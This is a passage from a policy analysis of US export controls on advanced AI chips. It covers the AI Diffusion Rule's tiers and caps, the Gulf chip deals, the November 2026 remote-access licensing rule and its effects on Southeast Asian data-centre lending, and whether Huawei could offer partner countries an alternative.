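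Patel and colleagues prefer to let Chinese companies rent chips outside China, because American companies would keep the profits and the US government could monitor the work. The government could also cut off access almost instantly, which it can't do with a chip in Shenzhen. They add that Chinese companies would be slightly less motivated to use domestic chips, and that American start-ups would keep benefiting from the open-weight models and software these companies publish. They still favour some restrictions, particularly on chipmaking tools.

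Renting out chips gives Washington more lasting leverage over inference than over training. If the United States cuts off a company that serves its customers from rented chips, the service stops or slows that day. But a company that has finished training a model can copy the parameters home and keep the model after it is cut off. The November rule requires licences for large rentals instead of banning them, so officials could approve inference for ordinary businesses while refusing large training runs. Supervising this would be difficult, because a cloud provider can easily see how many chips a customer uses but not always what the customer is computing.

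## Case evidence: chip access as a bargaining tool with other countries

China can make some AI chips, but most countries can make none. That should give the United States more leverage over Malaysia or Saudi Arabia than over China. However, many of these countries also need far fewer chips than China does. In return for access, Washington requires them to guard the chips and turn away Chinese suppliers, and some have also agreed to invest in the United States.

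### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No license for most local companies that certify compliance |
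| Middle | Most of the world, including Malaysia and the Gulf states | License needed, with approval likely up to a cap |
| Third | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | License needed, with refusal likely |

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027 as a whole. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so that comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

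Some purchases didn't count towards the cap. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. A company that passed a security review could become a "validated end user" and own far more, under a per-country limit set to rise from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. To qualify, cloud companies had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centers, according to Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs*. A government could also get its country's cap raised by up to 100% if it assured Washington that it would protect the chips.

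The cap was therefore partly a way to make companies and governments accept American conditions. Rhodium Group infers that one aim was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China had enough chips to offer an alternative.

The cap was less effective as a limit on training. A country that linked 50,000 H100s in one cluster, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, could have performed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the rule began to control closed models, in 58 days. The cap alone would not have prevented this, though few countries would have put all their chips into one project.

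No company ever had to comply with the chip limits, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before compliance was due to begin, that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US partners and allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the rule, noted that the middle tier included Israel, Switzerland and Portugal. The tiers also split the European Union's single market. The formal rescission followed in November 2026. The rule is good evidence of what US officials thought they could ask for, but no government ever had to decide whether to accept those terms.

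### Chips for the Gulf

The Trump administration replaced the general formula with individual deals. In May 2025 it announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Reuters reported preliminary terms that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE. Even if each chip counted as only two H100s, the maximum imports for one year would be 20 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap. The US and the UAE also announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

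In return, the UAE agreed to align its rules against diversion with American ones and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion across the US economy, and its state-backed AI company, Humain, arranged to buy an initial 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

Approvals took longer. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington had licensed the first sales, to American companies operating in the UAE, after the UAE made concrete plans for matching investments. The following month the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions.

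The order of events in the UAE suggests that withholding licenses worked. G42 had also said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. But the Gulf states offered money and cheap energy that American AI companies badly wanted, so the United States was probably under some pressure too.

### Export promotion and the new licenses

The US government also tries to make American AI easier to buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies offer foreign customers packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and federal agencies can help with financing and diplomacy. The Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced its November 2026 rule that the United States was still "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology".

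But these packages must comply with export controls, and the November rule tightened those for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the five as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and lets the Commerce Secretary add others. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries that need a license to have their own advanced chips made at foreign factories, which restricts one possible substitute.

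Under the exemption for American companies, Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without a license if the sale is properly reported, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. Malaysia might end up with just as many chips, but an American company would own more of them, and Washington can pressure that company directly.

The Diffusion Rule offered governments a larger cap in return for assurances. The November rule's summary lists only penalties. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

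### Shipments and loans since November

The new licenses immediately disrupted shipments. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report, Dell and Supermicro told customers in those four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Some of the disruption occurred because cloud companies did not know how to apply for the licenses they needed.

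Banks reacted too, and have begun to enforce US policy themselves, because a data center without chips can't repay its debts. The Indonesian cloud company Zankore signed a loan facility of up to $3.1 billion in September to buy Nvidia-powered equipment. *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Zankore has not drawn any of the money and that lenders are now asking whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain owns.

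Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion in total faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, with no cancellations reported so far. That is about a fifth of the $36.9 billion that data center borrowers in Asia and the Pacific had raised in 2026 by December 2. The separate limit on serving Chinese companies may have caused the problems with some of the four loans.

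Malaysia chose to cooperate with the US rule on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), published on November 18, the day before the rule took effect. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose.

### Governments with modest needs

A government that mainly wants to run existing models has much less to lose. At 3,900 chips per million users, a country with only the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed could provide an AI chat service to about 13 million people. If the computation needed per user then fell by a factor of three each year, the same chips could serve about 115 million people after two years, more than the population of Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, though not of Indonesia or Brazil. A downloaded open-weight model would be enough for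 such a service.

Agents would use up the chips' capacity much faster. If each person also gave an agent one job a day, the same 50,000 chips would serve only 3.6 million people at first. Cheaper inference therefore frees a government from American pressure only if the amount of AI it wants to use grows more slowly than the cost of inference falls.

The November rule could even help users with modest needs in the short run. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of live data center capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has links to China, and as much as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. If the China-linked tenants leave, local hospitals and ministries could rent the chips those tenants were using, unless American cloud companies take them first.

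### Huawei's sales abroad

Huawei is the most likely alternative supplier, but its reported foreign chip business is tiny. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but her office soon withdrew the statement. That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand chips at most to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed a deal. More than a year later, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) still described Huawei as exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

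Huawei's domestic orders are much larger. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia. That is about half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Foreign buyers also have to consider how Washington would react. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A country that bought a few thousand Ascends might risk its access to a much larger number of Nvidia chips.

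### Countries that want to host data centers

Hosting large data centers for foreign customers makes a country far more dependent on US-controlled chips than serving its own population does. These customers can choose between countries, and those training new models will want the latest chips. Open-weight models don't reduce this dependence much, because the host is selling computing power.

How much a host country values access to chips also depends on their rental price. A B200 in constant use earns about $79,000 a year at $9 an hour, but only $17,500 at $2. A glut of computing power would therefore reduce what a country like Malaysia would give up for more chips, even if it had no other supplier. In a shortage, it has a strong reason to accept American terms.

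Those terms can be expensive. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of data center capacity in Malaysia and Thailand has links to China. The US government is therefore asking both countries to risk much of their existing data center business to keep getting the chips that the rest depends on. The offer would be much less attractive if US demand did not replace the lost tenants.

### Whether strict rules push partners towards China

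Critics of the Diffusion Rule argued that it would hand other countries' AI infrastructure to China. From the New World warned that developing countries were making choices whose effects would last for decades. It argued that Chinese companies could expand there freely, spread their costs over more customers and use local feedback to adapt their models, as they had done with 5G networks.

According to Rhodium Group, US policy relies on the assumption that China has few chips to spare for other countries. If Huawei's manufacturers can't even meet Chinese demand, Washington can set conditions on other countries' access to US chips without worrying that China will make a better offer. Rhodium Group doubted that this assumption would hold, because Dutch and Japanese companies were still servicing the machines in Chinese chip factories, which gave those factories a chance to increase output.

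Whether Huawei can compete depends on what the buyer wants. The table is based on the assumptions that the Malaysian order was for Huawei's 910C and that the whole Abu Dhabi campus is filled with H100s using 1.4 kilowatts each.

| | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| Malaysia's withdrawn plan for 3,000 Ascends | 2,400 |
| Diffusion Rule cap for one country | 50,000 |
| Huawei's entire output in 2026 | 880,000 |
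| A five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | 3.6 million |

Huawei could fill ten orders the size of Malaysia's with less than 3% of its annual output, and Beijing might think that worthwhile even during a shortage at home. Supplying ten countries up to the Diffusion Rule's cap would take more than half of Huawei's annual output, and supplying the Abu Dhabi campus would take four years of output. The reply to the critics is therefore convincing for countries that want to host major data centers, but much weaker for those that need a few thousand chips.

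The 5G comparison works better for models than for chips. Huawei had plenty of network equipment to sell, but it has too few Ascend chips. Chinese companies can, however, supply open-weight models to any number of customers at almost no cost, and those models run on Nvidia hardware. Strict rules could therefore push a country towards Chinese AI while leaving it dependent on American chips.

### Concessions with more than one cause

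In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, as Washington wanted. But it was also negotiating over US tariffs at the time, so chip access may not have been the main reason. The Gulf investment pledges are just as hard to attribute to chip access. They cover much more than AI, and the UAE announced its largest, worth $1.4 trillion over ten years, two months before the chip deal. The governments have not published the full terms of these agreements, so outsiders can't tell what each side would have done without them. Licenses issued and chips delivered are better evidence than the announced sums.

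American motives are mixed too. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule as "long-awaited", which suggests the scandal affected when it was issued more than whether it was issued. The bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. If those two bodies aimed only to keep chips from China, the five countries are mainly bystanders, and the disruption to their data centers is a side effect.

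Garcia Herrero expects the outcome to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on January 10. She notes that China still has great leverage through rare earths. If Washington relaxed the rule as part of a deal with Beijing, Malaysia would regain easier access to chips without conceding anything, so a government that expects this has good reason to wait.
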